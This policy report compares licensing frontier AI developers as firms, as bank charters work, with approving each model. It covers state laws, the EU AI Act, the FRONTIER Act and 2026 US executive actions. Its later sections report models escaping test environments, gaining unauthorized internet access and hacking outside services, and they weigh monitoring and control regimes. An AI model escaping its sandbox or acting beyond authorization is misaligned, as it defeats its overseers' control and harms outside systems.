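# Licensing and Supervising Frontier AI Developers as Firms

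## What does it mean to license a firm rather than its products?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A firm license would be a revocable government permission that such a company needs in order to develop or deploy frontier AI. Most proposals for licensing AI would instead use model approval, in which officials review each model, training run or release and clear or refuse it. Governments have long licensed companies in other industries, above all in banking. They vet the people who own and run a bank, attach conditions to its license, and inspect it for as long as it operates.

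Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Defining these companies in law is harder. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), AI laws have mostly relied on computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the threshold on the company's spending. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

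Nobody needs a license to write ordinary software. Arguments for treating frontier AI differently often start from three difficulties that *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread widely once they exist. The feared harms include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and systems that deceive the people who build them. Some of these harms could occur before there is a product to test. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a rival country stealing a newly trained model from a badly secured computing cluster; a review at release would come too late. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to recent incidents in which models in internal use escaped their developers' test environments. It accepts that frontier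 risks are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) notes that the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Prize for their work on machine learning disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think it does, while Yann LeCun thinks the idea is ridiculous. Officials can't easily settle the question themselves, because most of what they know about these models is what the companies have chosen to disclose.

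### Registration, disclosure, certification and liability

Governments have several tools short of a license, and debates about AI often run them together.

Registration requires a person, firm or thing to be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in an activity. Cars, pesticides and securities offerings must all be registered. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a registry for frontier models in 2023. Developers would confidentially report a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, but would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. An official would therefore have no ground for rejecting a complete and honest filing, which is what separates registration from licensing. The difference can be smaller in practice, because a registry can have some of the powers of a licensing system. In Hadfield's scheme, business customers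 would face penalties for buying a model without checking its registration, and the government could suspend a registration to halt a model's use.

A disclosure duty requires a company to tell officials or the public something about itself, so a developer can satisfy it by candidly describing weak precautions. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

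Certification is an assessor's finding that a product, process or organization meets a written standard. A firm without a certificate can often still trade, and loses only the customers who care about certification. A certificate is in effect a license when the law forbids trading without one, as American aviation law does for airlines.

Liability comes after the harm, when a court orders the company to pay. SB 1047 would have combined liability with disclosure. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued when a failure of care led to such a harm. Developers would not have needed approval before they began training. Smith traces the support for licensing to a worry that some harms may be too severe for a remedy that starts only after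 they have happened.

Under a licensing system, the law prohibits an activity by default. Officials can lift the prohibition for applicants who meet stated criteria, and the permission lasts only while the holder keeps meeting its terms.

Licensing a firm does not determine how closely officials monitor it afterward. Drivers are licensed without an official riding along, while banks are supervised. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills divides supervision into two elements. First, supervisors can see non-public information without opening a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, interviewing staff at any level and sitting in on meetings. Second, they have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal guidance to delaying a product launch or taking enforcement action. For AI, Wills proposes a statute that would ban certain activities, such as training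 a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the company submitted to supervision. Wills recommends this with caution, because discretion invites arbitrary decisions and supervisors can grow deferential to the industry. The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve it.

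### What the license attaches to

Governments can apply most of these tools either to a product or to the company that makes it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines approval regulation as requiring a company to demonstrate a product's safety through testing and analysis before regulators allow the product on the market. The approach is based on how the US regulates aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Applied to AI, it becomes model approval, in which regulators decide on each new model separately. If ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is right that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on unspecified criteria, the US government already does something similar without a statute.

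"Licensing" can cover many arrangements between licensing a firm and licensing each of its products. In one that Smith sketches, Microsoft would need a license for a data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to deploy it. In a different version, the developer would get a single license before starting work and keep it by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. That single license is closer to a bank's, because it can outlast any particular model.

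In finance, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) distinguishes the two kinds of rule by what they constrain. An activity-based rule constrains one activity in isolation. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is activity-based, even if it binds only banks. An entity-based rule constrains the combination of activities inside a firm, such as a minimum capital requirement that ties a bank's own funds to the riskiness of its assets. By this test, a law that covered only large AI developers but judged each of their models in isolation would still be activity-based. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "entity-based" more loosely, chiefly for laws that apply to a company because of some trait, such as its spending. They also want the rules to cover a developer's procedures and activities, but take no position on how strict the rules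 should be.

### The life of a bank charter

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, publishes the nearest thing to a world standard for licensing banks, the 29 *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to assess countries' supervision, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. Under Principle 4, only licensed institutions may take deposits from the public, with limited exceptions. Others may not call themselves banks where the name would mislead people.

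Principle 5 requires that the licensing authority have the power to set criteria and reject applicants that do not meet them. At a minimum, the authority assesses the ownership and governance of the bank and its wider group, including whether directors and senior managers are fit for their posts, along with the bank's operating plan, internal controls, risk management and projected finances. Under two of the detailed criteria, the authority must also satisfy itself that the bank's structure will not obstruct later supervision or correction, and the supervisor must check that the bank continues to meet the licensing criteria after it has the license.

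In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, grants national banks their licenses, which Americans call charters. The OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) describes the procedure. At least five people form an organizing group, and they normally meet OCC staff before filing anything. The OCC won't accept an application that doesn't name the chief executive. The group submits a business plan, and each organizer, director, executive and principal shareholder submits a biographical and financial report, fingerprints and consent to a background check. The group also publishes a notice in a local newspaper, and the public generally has 30 days to comment.

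Examiners, the officials who inspect banks, then usually investigate in person. They interview the organizers and officers, assess whether the financial projections are realistic for that market, and may talk to community groups, local officials and rival banks. The OCC looks for competent management, enough capital for the plan, safe operation and a reasonable prospect of profit. It can refuse an applicant simply for failing to supply information it needs to decide. It aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application.

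Approval at this stage is preliminary. It lets the organizers raise money and hire staff, and it usually comes with written conditions that the OCC can enforce with fines. These conditions might set a minimum level of capital, or commit the bank to a plan for selling, merging or liquidating itself, at no cost to the federal deposit insurer, if the business falls short of its projections. The organizers have 12 months to raise their capital and 18 months to open, after which the approval lapses unless the OCC extends it. Examiners normally visit at least 14 days before the planned opening to check whether the board and managers are ready. The OCC issues the charter only when satisfied that the preparations are complete. A bank that wants insured deposits needs separate approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

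After a new bank opens, the OCC reviews its performance at least quarterly, sends examiners on site within six months and starts a full examination within twelve. This closer supervision generally lasts at least three years, and it doesn't end until the bank has met conditions that include earning profits in line with its plan for four quarters in a row. Examiners rate every bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market swings.

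Under the Basel Committee's Principle 11, supervisors can act on practices they judge unsafe without waiting for a bank to break a rule. They might begin by sending the board a written demand and requiring progress reports. Stronger measures include limiting the bank's current business, refusing new business, stopping payments to shareholders and replacing managers. Supervisors revoke the license only as a last resort. Principle 6 lets them reject the buyer of a controlling stake, so that nobody can avoid the licensing review by buying a bank that has already passed it.

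Very little of this concerns products. The OCC reads about planned products and services in the business plan, and it may require a new bank to seek its non-objection before departing significantly from that plan, but officials do not approve each loan.

### Why banks hold licenses as firms

A bank can fail even when each of its products looks sound on its own. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of shareholders' money. Each loan may be sensible, and each deposit account is simple and understood by its owner. Yet depositors can ask for their money today while borrowers repay over years, and if the loans lose more than 8 percent of their value, the bank can no longer cover what it owes. An inspector who checked the loans and accounts one at a time would find neither problem. Borio and colleagues write that leverage and liquidity mismatches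 arise from combinations of activities, so the core rules for financial stability apply to the whole firm.

The combination also changes from day to day. If loan officers relax their standards, or the treasurer switches to cheaper funding that lenders can withdraw overnight, an uninsured deposit that was safe in January can be risky by June, even though the bank has launched nothing new. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with medicines. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, but a drug already made and shipped does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later.

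Firm-level rules are not always better. Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules where an activity can break down even if the firms performing it survive, and where officials can regulate that activity effectively on its own. They also recommend combining the two kinds, as when a country both caps mortgage size and sets capital requirements.

The case for licensing AI developers as firms, as banks are licensed, depends heavily on how much more dangerous a finished model would become if it passed to a more careless company, or if it stayed where it was and the management got worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it would become much more dangerous. A widely used system faces new attacks all the time, so its safety depends on continuous monitoring, and a company that guards its algorithmic secrets badly can arm a foreign adversary whatever the properties of its own models. *Dedicated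 continuous supervision of AI companies* also treats finance as a more illuminating comparison than nuclear power, even though nuclear power has more obvious parallels to catastrophe.

Other facts fit the comparison less well. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect that some dangerous properties, if they appear, will arise during training and stay in the model, which seems more like a defect in a drug than lax lending by a bank. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download and alter a copy, and the developer's later conduct has little effect on what that copy does.

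## How close do current AI laws and proposals come to licensing developers?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a frontier AI developer to hold a license as a firm. Several laws make developers publish documents and report accidents. The European Commission can order a model off the market, and the US government has held models back without a licensing statute. The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a license only for the organizations that assess developers.

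| Measure | Status | Permission a developer needs | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | None | Seek fines after a violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | None | Seek fines after a violation |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | None before release | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| June executive order (US) | In effect | None; early access is voluntary | Nothing under the order itself, though officials have used export controls |
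| White House Accord (US) | Signed September 2026 | None | Nothing; the Accord has no penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill in the House | None, but larger developers must register | Suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Proposal | A satisfactory outside test of each powerful model | Block or reverse a release |

Licensing had stronger backing three years earlier. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability and revoke the license of anyone who broke its safety standards. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license companies that make sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep the license, a company would have had to maintain programs for managing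 risk, testing models before deployment and reporting accidents. This came close to licensing developers as firms, because the license depended on how the company ran itself. A bill in the 2023–24 Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. Congress enacted none of these proposals.

### State laws

States have filled some of the gap by requiring disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws. All three concern transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's written policy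 on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. All developers it covers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers do not need state approval of their frameworks before they develop or release a model.

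The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amendments also placed a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which charters New York's state banks and licenses its insurers.

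The department that houses the new office already vets owners, examines firms and revokes permissions, so its staff would need less training than most to supervise an AI developer as a firm. But the act gives the office no such authority over developers. It can gather information and report on them, but it cannot refuse a developer permission to operate because of unfit managers or poor security.

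### European powers over models and suppliers

The EU's AI Act also lets developers release models without prior approval, but gives regulators more power afterward. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

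The European Commission can recall a dangerous model from the European market, and no American state has an equivalent power. But a recall applies to one model at a time, and the Commission can order it without deciding whether the company that built the model should be allowed to train another.

Europeans have also discussed supervising AI developers under financial law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical when banks and insurers depend heavily on it. A lead supervisor can then demand information from the supplier, inspect its premises and issue recommendations. An AI developer could be designated if enough banks relied on its models.

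Under DORA, financial supervisors would oversee the developer on an ongoing basis, and no new statute would be needed. But the oversight would be narrow. If the developer ignored a recommendation, the authorities' last resort would be to make financial firms stop using its service, and it could still serve everyone else. DORA is also meant to keep the financial system running, so it would do little about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

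### How Washington controlled releases without a license

The US federal government moved from dismissing AI security risks to delaying releases within a few months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defense.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts called for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The White House assigned the work on frontier models to officials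 in the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and other bodies, and gave them 60 days to act.

The voluntary system became more coercive almost immediately. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

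The title is fair when applied to models. Officials decided which models the public could use, and a company that had met every published requirement could still have its product withdrawn. But the process lacked most of what makes a license predictable. An applicant for a bank charter can read the criteria beforehand, learn why the regulator refused, and know which conditions to keep meeting. The administration has kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on September 9 to publish it, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

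By then the White House had added a voluntary agreement that does concern companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported in October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force that follows up on the accord. The task force adopted its charter about ten days later, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

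On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines, which cover four of its goals. The companies have until December 31 to set up in-house teams for safety monitoring and bring in outside auditors to check their models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

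The Accord comes closer to the content of a firm license than the June order did, because it covers auditors, internal controls and board reviews, which a bank supervisor would also ask about. But it is much weaker in force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The government has used its strongest measures on individual models, while relying on promises when dealing with the companies themselves.

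### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed attempt to put federal oversight into law began as part of the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released for discussion in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes provisions ranging from AI literacy to international standards, of which the rules for frontier models matter most to developers. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its sweeping override of state AI laws.

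On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers only frontier models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented it as a way to protect the public while sparing developers a patchwork of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it, plus more. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it deployed the model. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include the theft of a model and a model deceiving its developer, as well as actual harm.

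Developers in the middle tier would also have to publish a safety framework that met minimum federal requirements, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they had. They would have to summarize the catastrophic risks from models they used internally at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the government. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping with weapons or escaping the developer's control. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

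One clause of the bill looks very much like a firm license. A developer in the upper two tiers "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and would be renewed every year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the result the first federal registry of frontier developers.

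The bill resembles a licensing law only in its wording. It does not require owners to be honest or managers to be competent, and the Under Secretary could not reject a truthful statement or cancel one already filed. The penalty set for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small compared with what these companies spend. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, but the company could end the violation by submitting the required form and payment.

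### Why its licenses go to the assessors

The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that assess AI developers, but not the developers themselves. Each developer in the top tier would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to do these assessments. To get a license, an organization would have to prove that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it would deal with problems it found. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if the organization later lost its independence, departed seriously from the plan or let its methods become obsolete.

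The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and it would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time. The annual audit is much narrower and checks only whether a company has followed its own framework.

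If an assessor concludes that a developer is guarding its models badly and recommends specific repairs, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate, and the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. If the assessor thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

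If the danger is serious but not imminent, the developer can apparently decline to make the repairs. The bill punishes it for failing to hire an assessor, denying access, skipping a report or misrepresenting the facts, but does not list failure to follow a recommendation as a violation. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, since one clause calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But the clause is among the rules for assessors, and developers do not hold licenses.

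If a model that an assessor had verified failed to meet the bill's standard, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the assessor's license, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Even then, the developer would keep operating, subject to any fines or emergency order.

The arrangement could appeal to a government short of technical staff, because officials would examine the methods of a few assessors and leave the daily work to those assessors. It may not reduce the government's work much, however, because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework that depends on private assessors, suggests that with roughly five frontier companies the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more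 independently.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a developer from developing, deploying or internally using a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time for this. It could apply for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

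How often a Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the definition, read literally, covers a present chance of a disaster that may be some way off. A cautious Secretary or a skeptical court might well insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

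Even on the broad reading, the order would name particular models and the practices that made them dangerous. It would also cover versions that the developer modified and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The developer could meanwhile work on anything unrelated. A bank supervisor can step in much earlier, before any loss is foreseeable.

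The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A new order like the one against Anthropic in June would be barred if it rested substantially on that ground, but might survive if it rested on another, such as foreign policy.

States would lose more authority under the bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its override of state law targets statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill's text bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement to obtain registration, accreditation "or other approval" in connection with catastrophic risk. New York therefore could not turn its new office into a licensing authority for frontier developers, and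 the federal government would not run one either.

Congress has little time left to pass this version. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

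### What the heads of the AI companies want

Leaders of AI companies have proposed systems with more power to block models than Congress has been willing to write into legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants one modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published after the June executive order, proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable. The testers might be public officials or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

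An important difference between proposals is whether a bad test result can block a model's release. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized requires a federal test before release, but the testers cannot stop the release, and the developer may go ahead if the testers miss their deadline. Under Amodei's plan, a bad result could keep a model off the market.

Amodei's proposal is still mostly a system for approving models. American aviation law requires certificates for both airlines and aircraft, and Amodei borrows chiefly from the rules for aircraft. Developers would have to protect their models, test their own defenses and report incidents, but no official would decide whether a company was fit to develop models.

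Amodei's more recent ideas cover more of what happens inside the firm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with lasting, employee-like access), limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors, and control over the pace of the whole field. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. The speed limits in particular would be hard to enforce one release at a time, because a company could spend months using one unreleased model to build the next. Someone would have to monitor the company between releases, as supervisors monitor banks.

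Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, favors a body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. The government has considered a similar plan, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organization funded by the firms it regulates, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA reviews each applicant's owners, finances and controls. It also inspects members and can fine or expel them.

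An AI regulator with all those features would be licensing firms, even if it were called something else. Expulsion would put a developer out of business, and the regulator could act on bad management even if the developer had not produced a bad model. If membership were voluntary, the regulator would be a trade association with standards, because a developer that disliked a ruling could resign.

Altman, who asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, now favors international certification. This could spare developers from satisfying a different regulator in every country. But a developer that failed to earn a certificate could keep training models unless the country where it worked required one for training.

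## What does licensing the firm catch that approving each model misses, and the reverse?

Officials who license companies can look inside them at any time, while officials who approve models deal with a company when it brings them a model. But a licensed company normally goes ahead unless officials object. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for starting regulation with the company in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They did not propose a license, but most of their reasons would support one.

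### Why computing power is a poor guide

SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a proxy for danger, though nobody had shown that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also improve when they use more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

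Even the total computation used in training is hard to define. It is unclear whether it should include the computation that produced artificial training data, or runs that failed and had to be restarted. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, and the developer trains that successor with fewer than 10^26 operations, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to settle such questions differently, and companies to keep their models just under the threshold.

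California has since settled one of them. Under SB 53, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The total still excludes computation used to produce answers.

The failings of compute thresholds don't by themselves favor licensing firms, because a model-approval law could decide who is covered in another way. For example, it could require approval for every new model from any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

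Model approval also requires officials to decide what counts as a new model, which is a more serious problem because it arises under any threshold. Developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every small change needs approval, work stops. If only large changes do, a company can make a model much more capable through a series of small changes without approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their systems, and disclose any big decision between reports, whatever the company calls it. A firm license could work this way, but a model approval has to apply to a specific model.

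Lawmakers could also drop the proxy and cover any model that shows dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for those properties, which would be serious because the public relies so heavily on the companies' own research. They are right, but firm licensing has a similar problem, because a company that could lose its license over what examiners find in its files has a reason not to run a test that might have alarming results. Under either system, the government would have to require certain tests and punish companies for skipping them. Firm licensing would have one advantage, which is that examiners could notice when a team had stopped running a test.

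### Risks that belong to no single model

The argument for licensing the firm is much stronger for dangers that no model review would reveal, because they can arise when the company hasn't asked anyone to approve a model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safeguards. Executives might secretly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such theft or sabotage.

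Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that can carry out long tasks on its own but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a second, much weaker model that does. Each might pass a review, but the two together could be dangerous. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below the threshold. Reviewers could test the combinations they knew about, but the company can create a new one at any time.

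Approving each model can also miss internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* considers three points at which officials could require approval: training a model, releasing its weights, and giving customers online access to it. A model kept for internal use would need approval only for training, before anyone knows what it can do. The developer might then use it to trade on financial markets, or to build the next model and monitor the company's security. If the model had aims its developer did not intend, the fault could spread to systems that no official had reviewed.

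Approvals can carry conditions, which narrows the gap between approving models and licensing firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers notify the government before a large training run and submit a risk assessment. In time, the run might also need regulators' approval. Belfield would add rules on cybersecurity, physical security and staff, and eventually inspections of data centers. A permit with all these conditions would address much of the risk of theft and sabotage. It would be close to a firm license, except that its conditions would apply only if the company had a run to approve.

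An examiner may also miss a risk that they have the power to look at. If executives hide from their own staff that they have abolished a safety check, they can probably hide it from an examiner for a while.

### The OpenAI pause of September 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a good test of these arguments because the trouble came before release. In July, models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four unnamed services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and still had its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold in mid-August.

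On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and gained limited access. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). The company then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case for the work, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk was acceptable, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

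A review at release would have come too late. A permit for the training run might have helped, because officials would have read the safety case first, but they would probably have accepted the same assumption unless they tested the network themselves. The company's own monitoring caught the model, and no government office could have reacted within two and a half hours. A regulator could have helped most months earlier, by requiring such monitoring and trying to get past it.

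Afterward, the two systems would have given officials very different powers. The flaw was in OpenAI's network controls, and the company was worried enough about its other work to stop that as well. An official who had approved one training run could have suspended that run, while a supervisor of the whole firm could have ordered the wider pause and decided when to end it. OpenAI made both decisions itself. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on October 1. That may have been the right date, but the company that decided when to end the pause was also the one bearing its cost.

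OpenAI has since adopted its own reviews, which are required before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to public release. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate controls for each stage.

In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up its equipment wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Model approval relies on outside testing, and more testing could lead to more accidents of this kind. A firm license could prevent these accidents only if it also covered contractors.

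### What a review of the model adds

Eight days after its model got online, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorized.

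That judgment depended on evidence about one model and had little to do with whether OpenAI was honest or well organized. Some dangerous traits can appear unexpectedly in training, even at a careful company, so an examiner who studied only the developer's procedures could find nothing wrong with them and miss the danger.

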